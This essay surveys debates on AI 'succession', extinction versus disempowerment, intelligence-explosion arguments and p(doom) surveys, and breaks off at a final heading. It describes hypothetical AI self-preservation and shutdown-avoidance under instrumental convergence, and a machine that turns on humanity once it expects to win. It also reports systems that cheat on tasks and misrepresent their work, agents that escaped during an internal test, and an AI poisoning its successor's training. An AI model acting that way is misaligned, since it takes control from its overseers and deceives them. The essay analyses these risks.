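Writers use "succession" for at least four different futures. In the bleakest, machines inherit the world after humans are gone. Moravec expected this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he described humanity as "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Torres quotes him as saying he was cheerful about concluding that humanity was "in its last century". He could be cheerful because he thought of the machines as our children. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller reached a similar conclusion on moral grounds. He argued that people have a strong reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so with fairly little sacrifice, and that replacing humanity with artificial creatures who have better lives may be one way to do it.

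Machines could also rule while humans live on. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" to mean the belief that people should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species. On this view, unlike Moravec's, the species still has a future. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had denied that he or his company supports a handover, but Williams thinks that Amodei's writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan. Not building superintelligence is the only alternative he considers at least as good.

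In the future Kurzweil describes, people merge with machines and so become their own successors. The extreme version is uploading, in which a computer runs a copy of a person's mind. Torres reports that Altman was one of 25 people who had signed up by 2018 with a company that hoped to preserve their brains for this purpose.

Finally, our descendants might alter their bodies so much that they no longer belong to our species. The investor Peter Thiel wants people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, but he says he doesn't want to be "just a computer program that simulates me". Ord thinks that reaching our full potential would probably involve becoming "something beyond the humanity of today".

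Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by trial and error), argues that some form of succession is inevitable. He set out four steps in an interview with Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
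4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans. His conclusion depends mostly on the last step, which isn't obvious, since the smartest people don't usually govern countries. Even if all four steps are right, the conclusion is only about who holds power. It is compatible with any of the four futures, including those in which nobody dies. Patel accepted all four steps and still wanted to know what kind of change he was agreeing to. He said that a Russian unhappy with the tsar in the early 1900s would have been wise to ask the same question before supporting a revolution.

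In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then is no longer needed. Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) asks whether people should expect replacement or disempowerment. Musk's post doesn't answer that, because he didn't say what would happen to humans.

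### Is "succession" a euphemism?

The debate's best-known phrase comes from Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, who defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence with such great abilities and moral worth that you would be happy to see it take over government from humans and decide what becomes of life. In June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea in a San Francisco mansion. Not every speaker at such events has agreed with him. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told one invitation-only audience that AI could be "just a tool for us".

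Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, calls these views "pro-extinctionism" and says their supporters disguise them with two linguistic tricks. One is to define "humanity" to include whatever replaces us. The other is to oppose only final extinction, in which we die out and leave no successors. Someone can then campaign against "human extinction" while hoping that *Homo sapiens* will disappear.

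A year later Torres also objected to the term "AI successionism", which Vox applies to people who would hand the world to AI even if humans went extinct. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, replies that many people reject this but still want posthumans to take over, so long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Because the term excludes these people, it makes them look like opponents of replacement.

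Torres is right that the two definitions can make people seem to agree when they don't, but calling this a "trick" is often unfair. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill openly state that they use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status. Readers of their paper know what they mean, although people who hear only a slogan based on it may not. Torres's main example of such a slogan is the 2023 statement, signed by Altman and others, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. Both sides would call it a disaster if an AI killed everyone and then made paperclips, and they would disagree only if the AI had a life worth living.

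The charge of euphemism also doesn't fit everyone Torres names. Shiller wrote openly that we should "engineer our extinction". Yudkowsky said he would accept the loss of humanity if it were the only way, and a reliable one, to bring about superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. That is a serious statement, but it isn't a plan to replace anyone. Faggella's definition requires people to give up government but doesn't require them to die. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites him as one of the successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, but notes that his position still leaves humanity open to replacement.

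Torres answers that *Homo sapiens* probably wouldn't survive if posthumans ruled the world. That may be right, but it is a prediction about how posthumans would behave, so it needs its own evidence and can't be part of the definition of "succession."

Sutton instead replies that people can choose whether to count AIs as part of humanity. They can see them as offspring and be proud, or see them as strangers and be horrified. Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, so calling someone human is no reason to be comfortable about handing them power. I think this is the best point in the exchange, and it applies to Torres as well. If Torres proves that a future counts as extinction, Shiller can agree and still think it would be an improvement.

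Sutton also questions whether humans have much control to lose. He told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, and his interview with Faggella is titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. Most individuals do lack control, but the people who make the decisions are still human, and others can sometimes replace them. Under a permanent AI ruler, humans would neither make the decisions nor be able to replace the ruler.

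Some opponents of succession accept it as a last resort. *Why I am not a successionist* argues that trying to build a worthy AI successor makes sense if human extinction is nearly inevitable, but rejects choosing one because it would be "better". A forecaster may therefore give succession a high probability, and even prepare for it, without wanting it.

The two sides also disagree about how common these views are. Torres considers them close to mainstream in Silicon Valley. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks few people believe AI should replace humans, but that those who do hold very influential positions.

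### Four futures

Four invented futures show how much depends on the definitions:

- **Machines alone.** All humans die, and machines continue civilisation.
- **Uploading.** Over a century everyone chooses to become software, and no biological humans remain.
- **Comfortable pets.** Humans live well, but AI systems decide everything.
- **Two branches.** Enhanced descendants can no longer have children with unenhanced people, who are still alive and share power with them.

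The table applies Torres's three definitions and the wider definition of "humanity" that Greaves and MacAskill use. It treats uploads as different beings from the people they replace. It counts normative extinction only if *Homo sapiens* no longer exists. Torres's wording doesn't include that condition, but without it normative extinction could happen while billions of people were alive and well.

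| Future | Terminal | Final | Normative | Humanity includes descendants of comparable moral status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines alone | Both | Succession | Both if the machines lack what matters, otherwise succession | Neither if the machines qualify, otherwise both |
| Uploading | Both | Succession | Both if the uploads lack what matters, otherwise succession | Neither if the uploads qualify, otherwise both |
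| Comfortable pets | Succession | Succession | Succession | Neither if the machines qualify, otherwise succession |
| Two branches | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

None of these definitions takes into account how people disappear. The top two rows differ only in the name of the successor, even though everyone might have been murdered in one future and have made a free choice in the other. The definitions therefore leave out the most important fact for anyone who thinks that only the process of going extinct can be bad.

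The wider definition of humanity was meant to include our descendants. If AI systems count as part of humanity under it, then humanity still controls its future and has not been disempowered, even if every biological human has lost control and lives as a comfortable pet. People who use this definition should say "biological humans" when they talk about disempowerment.

Even the case of the two branches, which seems the easiest, depends on a convention. Many biologists treat populations that can't interbreed as separate species, so the unenhanced people would still be *Homo sapiens*. But some biologists follow a rule that a parent species ceases to exist whenever it splits in two. Under that rule, *Homo sapiens* would become extinct when the split was complete, although nobody had died. If the enhanced branch took over the government, the case would become one of succession, and if the last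 unenhanced person then died, it would be terminal extinction too.

Uploading, or copying human minds into software, is the hardest case to classify. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) asks whether humanity is extinct if no biological humans remain but uploads are still running, and leaves the question open. The answer depends partly on whether an upload is the same person as the original. Moravec thought it was, because he believed a person is a pattern, not the material that carries it. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci thinks uploading yourself would be "a very technologically sophisticated" form of suicide.

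Torres sides with Pigliucci and argues that an upload isn't you, because a computer can run two copies of an uploaded mind. If both copies were you, and one was in France and the other in China, you would be in two places at once, which makes no sense.

*A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) makes part of this argument precise. A "recognition criterion" is a rule for deciding which of something's descendants inherit its identity. If two descendants are interchangeable in the description that the rule uses, and the cases it has to decide treat them alike, then every possible rule must give them the same status. So no rule based on such a description can recognise one of two perfect copies of your mind as you and reject the other. A rule may still recognise both or neither, and the result doesn't favour either answer. Torres's argument is a good reason not to say that two copies are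 both *identical* to the original, but it doesn't show that a single upload that was never copied is someone else.

If an upload is the same person, the label "succession" in that row of the table is wrong, because no other beings have taken over. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct on the terminal definition, even though nobody had died. If an upload is a different person, billions of people have died expecting to wake up in a computer. The uploads' own reports couldn't settle which is true, since a perfect copy would remember starting the upload and sincerely say that it had survived.

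A forecaster can avoid the question by predicting only something countable, such as no biological human being alive on 1 January 2200. That prediction would come true in either of the first two futures if the change was complete by then. Anyone using its probability to measure danger would therefore also need to know how much of that probability comes from people choosing to upload.

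## Whether extinction or succession follows from a Singularity

People who expect the Singularity to wipe out humanity, or to end its control of the world, usually have an intelligence explosion in mind. Their argument has five premises:

1. An intelligence explosion occurs.
2. It produces a superintelligence.
3. The superintelligence has aims that conflict with human survival or human control.
4. It has the power to act on those aims.
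5. Nothing stops it.

If all five premises are true, humans either die out or lose control of their future. Only the first is about a Singularity, or the first two if the speaker's definition includes the arrival of superintelligence. The rest are about a machine's motives, its power and the defences against it.

People can therefore believe that an intelligence explosion is imminent without expecting a disaster. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) lists three beliefs that many people in AI safety share: AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Someone could accept all three and still expect the transformation to bring mostly benefits, such as cures for diseases.

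Suppose a forecaster gives each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If an explosion has already occurred, four premises remain, and the chance of disaster by this route is about 41 per cent. If superintelligence exists too, it is about 51 per cent. The forecaster's "risk if there is a Singularity" is therefore about 41 or 51 per cent, depending on whether "Singularity" means only the explosion or also includes superintelligence.

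### Whether an explosion would produce superintelligence

Klainerman and Thorstad doubt the first premise because they question whether AI can keep accelerating its own progress. Fast progress could also stop short of superintelligence. Chan and colleagues note that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

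The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the second premise. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue against treating it as something like a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later that year, they explain why they had said so little about recursive self-improvement. They think many of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems themselves, so better designs can't remove them. For example, patients in a drug trial take just as long to get better however capable a medical AI becomes. They also consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

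They contrast chess with forecasting. A machine can far outplay a human at chess by using enormous amounts of computation. But they think trained teams with fairly simple tools can already extract almost all the useful information in the data when predicting elections, so a far better machine could improve little on their predictions. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will outclass people at every task. But a system no better than the best humans at predicting elections could still be dangerous if it were far better at hacking and designing viruses, particularly if it could run as millions of copies.

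The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will be so capable that claims about what AI can't do will be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) calls the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement.

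The normal-technology view may be a good reason to expect no explosion. But it is a weak reply to the claim that humanity would be in danger *if* there were one, because Narayanan makes an exception for that case.

### Whether its aims would conflict with ours

Some people hope that a mind much more intelligent than ours would also be morally better. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, connects this hope with the Kantian tradition, in which greater rationality brings a better understanding of morality and ability to act on it. If that is right, the third premise is probably false, however fast AI progresses.

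Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that agents of high or low intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal they pursue for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi, or to count the grains of sand on a particular island.

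Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have room for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also answers the Kantian objection without denying that there are moral truths. Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be brilliant at planning. A machine might similarly be unable to appreciate morality while being better than anyone at achieving its goals.

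The orthogonality thesis is only about what is logically possible, as Bostrom says in a note. It therefore defeats one argument that superintelligence would be safe, but it doesn't give a probability that superintelligence would be dangerous. Bostrom adds that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to create than human-like values. This is plausible if programmers write the goal themselves. Developers now train AI systems on huge amounts of human writing instead, which makes it less clear which goals are easier to create.

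Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, try to fill this gap in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems more than they design them, and that training rewards a system for behaving well but doesn't determine what it will want once it has new options. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who sought energy-rich food, yet people later invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would want strange things and would kill everyone in pursuing them.

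The comparison with evolution makes it reasonable to expect some mismatch between training and aims. But developers, unlike evolution, can test a system, find a fault and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that trial and error won't work with a superintelligence, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. The disagreement is then about how much developers can learn from weaker systems. The book's forecast also depends on somebody building superintelligence, but this part of the argument is the same whether superintelligence comes from an intelligence explosion or from fifty years of steady work.

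Chan and colleagues report that current AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. This is good evidence that training doesn't reliably produce the behaviour developers want. It is much weaker evidence about the systems' long-term aims, since a system that cheats on a programming test may only be trying to pass it.

### How a harmless aim becomes a threat

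A machine that wants to calculate pi has no quarrel with anybody. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why it might harm people anyway. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many different agents would have reason to pursue them. He discusses five:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent that still exists next year can go on working towards its goal.
- **Keeping its present goals.** If someone changed its goal, it would stop working towards the old one.
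- **Greater intelligence.** Better reasoning usually leads to better plans.
- **Better technology.** It can then do more with the same materials.
- **More resources.** Energy and matter are useful for nearly everything.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar case in 2008. He called such goals "basic drives", meaning tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom shares the idea but dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that the machine might resist. He points out that people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

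Giving an agent a modest goal may not limit the resources it uses. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using extra resources to check that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as nothing else it could do is worth more.

Bostrom limits the thesis to "many" agents in a "wide range" of situations. An agent that lacks efficient technology or has equally powerful rivals might lose more than it gains by seizing more resources. His clearest case is a superintelligence with no serious opposition, so the argument for the third premise partly depends on assuming the fourth and fifth.

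Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a machine could calculate 100 times as many digits of pi by taking over the world as by cooperating with people, but would calculate none if it tried and failed. On average, it would calculate more digits by trying whenever its chance of success was above 1 per cent. If taking over would only double the number of digits, that chance would have to be above 50 per cent. Whether a machine with this aim cooperates therefore depends on its power. People could observe years of good behaviour from a weak system and learn little about what a stronger one would do. Bostrom warns that such an agent would turn on humanity as soon as it expected to do better that way.

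The thesis supports a loss of human control more strongly than it supports extinction. A machine that wants to avoid being switched off has to stop people from doing so, but it could do that by disarming them. Extinction would also require the machine to judge that the survivors are still a threat, or that they use something it values more than their lives. Such a judgment is likely if the machine always wants more resources and doesn't care about people at all. If it cares even slightly, it might leave them a planet, and the result would be succession without extinction.

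### Capability, power and the defences

The fourth premise is easy to overlook because people often use "more intelligent" and "more powerful" interchangeably. Narayanan and Kapoor separate the two in passages from the original essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). They expect people and organisations to keep control, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the dispute is mainly about this distinction. People who fear superintelligence assume that more capable models will be more powerful, so they ask how to control them. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation can determine how much power a capable model gets.

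Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control an AI without aligning it, or giving it the right aims, first. A bank doesn't need every cashier to be honest, because it also has audits, locked doors and limits on withdrawals. They say that controlling AI similarly doesn't seem particularly hard. In their view, risks arise when organisations deploy AI, which usually happens slowly, with many opportunities to intervene. They point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it.

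The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for this view, because the OpenAI agents escaped during an internal test, before any customer had deployed them. Chan and colleagues warn that companies generally use their most advanced systems internally first, so much of the danger could come before the slow and well-supervised stage. But OpenAI shut the agents down, so the incident is also evidence that the outer defences can work when the inner ones fail.

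Chan and colleagues also list reasons why an explosion might not be so dangerous, most of which bear on the last two premises:

- Even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time.
- AI could speed up safety research too.
- If rivals quickly obtain the same technology, no single company or state gains an overwhelming advantage.
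- In areas where defending is easier than attacking, better AI could make the world more stable.

They present these as reasons for uncertainty, which seems right because none of them reliably protects against every danger. For instance, rapid diffusion helps prevent one company from dominating the world, but it also gives more people access to dangerous systems.

Narayanan is a critic of the superintelligence view, but like Chan and colleagues, he worries that AI research could become a closed loop without people. He thinks that control could fail if this happened, and that regulators should focus on that loop, though he expects it to be harder to reach than Chan and colleagues do. In a comment on Anthropic's figures for automated research, he says that handing tasks to AI is very different from an intelligence explosion, and that people will remain a bottleneck because some of the work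 is too hard to specify. He considers this bottleneck essential for staying in control.

### Explosions that kill nobody

An intelligence explosion isn't sufficient for extinction if it could happen and leave people alive. In Kurzweil's scenario, for example, people merge with machines. This may count as succession, depending on the definition, but it needn't involve any deaths.

An explosion that brought only the benefits Chan and colleagues describe would also meet their definition in full. Medical cures could arrive years or decades sooner, as could technologies such as factories that assemble products atom by atom. Some of these benefits might even make extinction less likely, for example if better medicine stopped a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone.

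These examples show only that extinction isn't guaranteed. Smoking doesn't guarantee lung cancer either, and non-smokers sometimes get it, but smoking makes it much more likely. Similarly, an intelligence explosion could be neither necessary nor sufficient for extinction and still be the main reason to fear it.

### Losing control without an explosion

An intelligence explosion isn't necessary for extinction either, since an asteroid could cause it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could displace humanity without a sudden burst of progress, even if no AI ever plotted to seize power.

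They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Businesses make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because their work is useful. If AI does the work more cheaply, this connection weakens. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to listen to its citizens. Past tyrannies depended on human workers and soldiers, which limited how badly they could treat everyone, but a state run by machines might not have that limit.

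Kulveit and colleagues don't think people could easily stop the process even if they noticed it. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence both the state and public opinion. People may also stop training for careers they expect AI to take over, which would make those careers easier for AI to take over.

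In the milder outcome, people grow richer while their share of the economy, and their say in it, shrinks towards nothing. In the harsher one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford to live. If human incomes doubled while land became 100 times as expensive, for example, people could buy only a fiftieth as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is plausible. It follows less directly than the loss of control, though, since it requires that nobody with power, human or machine, spends a tiny part of a vast economy on keeping people fed.

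Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects the path to branch or even reverse, because people have historically reacted to new technologies by organising, resisting and fighting over them. This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. It is less fair to say that Kulveit and colleagues ignore resistance, because they explain why they expect it to fail. Neither side has much evidence about whether it would.

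Jedlička also describes a "social singularity", an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect the technological one. He compares it to a healthy bank that collapses because its customers believe it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. Chan and colleagues describe a case that would qualify, in which a state attacks a rival because it fears what the rival's intelligence explosion would allow it to do. Fear of the Singularity can therefore lead to war, and so raise the probability of extinction, even if no Singularity occurs.

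Whether gradual disempowerment happens "without a Singularity" depends on the definition. It involves no intelligence explosion, but an economy run by machines might well grow by more than 20 per cent a year, which would meet Nordhaus's threshold for a historical break. Machines taking over from humanity is also one of the meanings on Sandberg's list.

People who want to prevent a disaster may be wrong to concentrate on an intelligence explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that nearly every discussion of AI safety he comes across in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that these are the right questions. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument raises a similar doubt, because the machine they fear would be just as deadly if it arrived slowly.

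### What speed adds

Faster AI progress makes several of the premises more likely. Müller notes that how hard it is to control a superintelligence depends largely on how fast AI reaches that level. Chan and colleagues give three reasons why an intelligence explosion would increase the danger.

The first is that society would have less time to prevent harm or adapt to it. Suppose that a government takes two years to pass and enforce a safety law after a new problem appears. At today's pace, AI will have advanced by two years in that time. If progress is ten times as fast, it will have advanced by the equivalent of 20 years. AI can speed up some defences too, particularly in computer security, where attack and defence are both mostly digital. In biology it may help attackers more. AI could design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture,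 distribute and administer a vaccine.

Chan and colleagues' second reason is that people would lose oversight of AI research as they did less of it. They would have fewer chances to notice a fault, and eventually less of the expertise needed to fix it. A system with the wrong aims might also "poison" the training of its successor, so that the fault outlasted the original system. This is the main way an explosion could affect the third premise. It would make a superintelligence's bad aims harder to catch, though it wouldn't in itself make those aims worse.

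Finally, an explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and AI software doubles in quality every 4.5 months. The leader's software is then about 1.6 times as good as the rival's. If both companies speed up tenfold and the rival stays three months behind, the leader's software is about 100 times as good. The rival might catch up by copying, or the leader might pull even further ahead by speeding up first. Chan and colleagues argue that the usual checks on a company or state depend on nobody being able to vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else, so those checks would stop working if the gap became that large. People could then lose control of their future to a few other people, even if the AI is obedient.

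### One forecast, three definitions

The danger therefore depends on how fast and how far AI progresses, and definitions of the Singularity differ on both. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much the choice of definition matters. A forecaster puts the chance of human extinction this century at 10 per cent overall and 2 per cent if there is no Singularity, but hasn't said what "Singularity" means.

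Suppose that the word refers to an event with a 40 per cent chance of happening. Worlds without it then contribute 60 per cent of 2 per cent, or 1.2 percentage points, to the total risk. The remaining 8.8 points must come from the 40 per cent of worlds with a Singularity, so the risk in those worlds is 8.8/40, or 22 per cent. The same calculation for a looser and a stricter definition gives very different answers:

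| What "Singularity" means | Chance that it happens | Implied chance of extinction if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI noticeably speeds up AI research | 90% | 11% |
| AI compresses years of progress into months | 40% | 22% |
| That happens, and superintelligence follows within a year | 10% | 82% |

Depending on the definition of the Singularity, this forecaster could be giving humanity an 11 per cent or an 82 per cent chance of dying out after it. A conditional forecast means nothing until the forecaster has defined the condition. Some definitions are inconsistent with the other two numbers, because if the event they describe has less than about an 8 per cent chance of happening, the risk of extinction after it would have to exceed 100 per cent.

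The table is a little unrealistic because it keeps the risk without a Singularity at 2 per cent for every definition. Under the strictest definition, a world in which AI compresses years of progress into months but doesn't reach superintelligence within a year has no Singularity. The table therefore gives that world the same risk as one in which AI research never speeds up, which few people who worry about AI would accept.

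A more careful forecaster might begin with the possible worlds and apply the definitions afterwards:

| World | Chance | Risk of extinction | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research doesn't noticeably speed up | 10% | 2% | 0.2 points |
| It speeds up noticeably, but not by years into months | 50% | 4.6% | 2.3 points |
| Years into months, but no superintelligence within a year | 30% | 15% | 4.5 points |
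| Years into months, and superintelligence within a year | 10% | 30% | 3 points |

The forecaster's beliefs are the same under all three definitions of the Singularity, and the total risk of extinction is still 10 per cent. Counting the last three rows as the Singularity makes the risk 11 per cent if it happens and 2 per cent if it doesn't. Counting the last two makes the figures 19 and 4 per cent, and counting only the last makes them 30 and 8 per cent.

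The same ambiguity can make two people appear to agree. Suppose both give a 20 per cent chance of extinction if there is a Singularity and 2 per cent if there isn't. If the first uses "Singularity" for the event with a 90 per cent chance and the second uses it for the one with a 10 per cent chance, the first puts the total risk of extinction at 18.2 per cent and the second at 3.8 per cent.

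## What people are estimating when they give a probability of extinction

People who work on AI often ask one another for a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Millions of other people learned of this habit in September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote a post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and it drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

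Axios listed similar figures from better-known people. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction, and Musk has put the chance as high as 20 per cent. Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly".

### What a p(doom) leaves open

These numbers are estimates of different things. Hubinger and Hinton named extinction, whereas Amodei's phrase could also cover a permanent dictatorship or a pandemic that kills a billion people. Of the four figures, only Hubinger's has a deadline. The deadline matters because a risk of 10 per cent in every decade would add up to about 54 per cent by 2100.

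A p(doom) estimate may also not specify the cause. Terrorists might use AI to design a virus, or an AI system might escape human control. People usually call both "doom", although only the second requires a machine with dangerous aims.

Finally, the probability may or may not be conditional on somebody building very advanced AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, stated his assumptions clearly. If people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and in that case "most people could die". His forecast has two conditions, and even if both are met, some people might survive.

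Hinton's estimates show how confusing an unstated condition can be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives his estimate as 50 per cent, taken from a list on Wikipedia, but Axios reports 10 to 20 per cent. Both figures could be right if the higher one is conditional on superintelligence existing and the lower one includes a good chance that it never will. The figures could also differ because he changed his mind.

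Estimates range from effectively zero, the view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99 per cent, the figure given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's argument about power-seeking. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Some of them may never have considered the argument, while others may not have read about it because the whole subject seemed implausible to them.

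In May 2023, Altman and many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement gives no probability, so someone with a p(doom) of 1 per cent could sign it as sincerely as someone at 90 per cent. The signatures are good evidence that prominent people take the risk seriously, but not of how large they think it is.

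### The AI Impacts survey

Surveys at least give many people the same wording. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote in October 2023 to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15 per cent) replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed, all versions of the claim that researchers see a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

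Each researcher in the survey saw one of three questions, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so none was about extinction alone. The shares in the last column come from the 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
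| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median estimate for it was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for all of them. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves. The doubling also overstates how much the answers differed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent when the share answering 10 or more passes one half, and that share differed by only four percentage points between the two questions.

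The means are two to three times as high as the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. A journalist could therefore accurately report the answer to the first question as either "5 per cent" or "16 per cent".

Grace and her colleagues also asked everyone to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome got a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 9 per cent. This mean is not higher than in the table, even though the question assumes very capable AI. Perhaps people give less to the worst outcome when they have to divide a fixed total.

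In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5 per cent refers to literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents commented on other kinds of disaster. A researcher who answered 5 per cent might have meant 5 per cent for extinction, or 5 per cent for disempowerment and almost nothing for extinction.

Other questions dealt with an intelligence explosion, which the survey described as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years once AI does nearly all research. About 300 people judged the argument that this could happen, and their median estimate was a roughly even chance that it was broadly correct. But none of the three extinction questions mentions an explosion, so the published answers don't give the probability of extinction if one occurs. Multiplying the even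 chance by 5 per cent would be a mistake, because the 5 per cent already covers futures with and without an explosion.

### Who answers, and in what format

Other groups have given very different answers to the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent from an audience at Harvard that answered an adapted version before the event began. The audience had chosen to attend, and the adapted version added the word "unimpeded", so both the people and the wording differed. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for specialists in existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

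This suggests that worried researchers may also have been keener to answer the original survey. Grace reasonably replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5 per cent.

The format of the answer may matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 per cent among people who answered with a percentage. Among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, it was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

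Grace says that, as far as she knows, this result has appeared only once. She adds that a researcher who means one in a million but feels obliged to give a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good reply to the objection that respondents were rounding, but a weaker one if many people have no definite probability in mind and base their answers on the scale they are shown. In that case, the use of percentages may have raised their answers, and the examples, which included a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, may have lowered them.

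### Experts against superforecasters

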